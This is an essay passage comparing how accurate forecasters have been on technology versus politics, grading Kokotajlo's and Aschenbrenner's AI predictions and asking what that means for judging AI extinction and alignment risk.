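Long-range forecasts in world politics suggest that forecasting skill can be narrow. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock collected predictions, up to 25 years ahead, of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. By 2022 the outcomes were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reported in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders, where expertise had not helped in the shorter-range forecasts.

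The samples were small and the forecasters were in a hurry, so the details may not hold up. Still, knowing a lot helped with only one of the two subjects, even though both belong to international politics. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helps when experts can find out whether their judgments were right. AI researchers get this feedback about test scores every few months, but nobody gets it about extinction.

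Distant forecasts also require skills that near ones do not. One of them is adding up risk over time. If an event has a constant and independent chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. Many people give a much lower figure because they stay close to the yearly one. A forecaster may judge next year's risk very well and still make this mistake.

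Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, lets us compare one forecaster's accuracy on different subjects. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (December 2026), Nardo argued that the essay was right about technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. ("Alpha" is investors' slang for an edge over everyone else.) More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that text-predicting programs would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then work as agents. His estimate of the size of 2024's largest training run was also close.

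But Kokotajlo had also expected a great wave of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, one run by a coalition of Christians. Neither happened as he described. He reviewed the essay in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and Nardo quotes him saying he was "probably just wrong" about AI changing people's political opinions.

In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded 35 claims for the first three years. The yearly figures add up to 19 fully correct, nine partly correct or unclear, and seven wrong. The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. These grades are rough, since by the reader's own account they took about an hour and rested mostly on intuition.

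Nardo's explanation is that technical progress follows fairly steady trends, so people can predict it by extending a graph and believing the result, even if it sounds like science fiction. No graph shows how the public will react to an AI disaster, or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo sees the same pattern in *AI 2027*, whose technical forecasts have held up better than its prediction about China's AI companies. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, Kokotajlo also foresaw a political decision, the American restrictions on selling chips to China. His only error was expecting them in 2024 instead of 2022.

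*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, has a similar record. It predicted AGI by 2027 and an arms race with China that would lead the American government to start its own AGI project. Two years later, one grader sorted eight of its main predictions:

- On track: the growth of effective compute, huge investment in data centres (which had gone even faster than predicted), and models that outdo college graduates at office work.
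- Wrong: that freely available models would fade away while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods.
- Undecided: AGI by 2027, and the government project.
- Too early to grade: an intelligence explosion before 2030, and a decisive military advantage from superintelligence after that.

Chinese models that anyone could download were by then only three to six months behind the best American ones. A commenter thought it too harsh to call this prediction plainly wrong, because the best models were still private and investors were paying enormous sums for the companies that owned them. The grader also warned that numerical predictions are the easiest to check, so such scorecards tend to favour them over predictions about strategy.

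The miss on free models is hard to classify as either technological or political, because it concerns how fast companies learn from one another. It affects some claims about danger. If rivals can catch up within months, guarding American laboratories delays them little, and keeping dangerous models away from criminals is harder. The case for racing also looks weaker if nobody can win a lasting lead. But none of this shows whether developers can control the models they build.

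AI may soon let researchers study these differences properly. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers can give these systems thousands of questions of many kinds, far more than the tournament's volunteers could answer. Alexander writes that researchers don't yet know how quickly the systems' performance falls on less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another. Most questions about the danger from AI are of that type.

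Nardo also credits people who forecast AI with having predicted misalignment by reasoning about it. If that is right, people who were good at predicting technology may deserve some extra trust about alignment. But they used different methods for the two sets of predictions. They could forecast computing power and test scores by extending trends, and there is no comparable series of measurements for how well a superhuman AI would obey its developers. Skill at extending trends is therefore weak evidence that a person's arguments about alignment are sound.

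Extinction also depends on more than alignment. After the tournament, one defender of the superforecasters argued that an AI could wipe out humanity only by winning some kind of struggle, and that people who build software are not experts on wars or weapons. Superforecasters might well be better judges of how governments and armies would respond. They made a larger error than the experts about the olympiad, but that is no reason to distrust them on this question or to think the experts know more about it.
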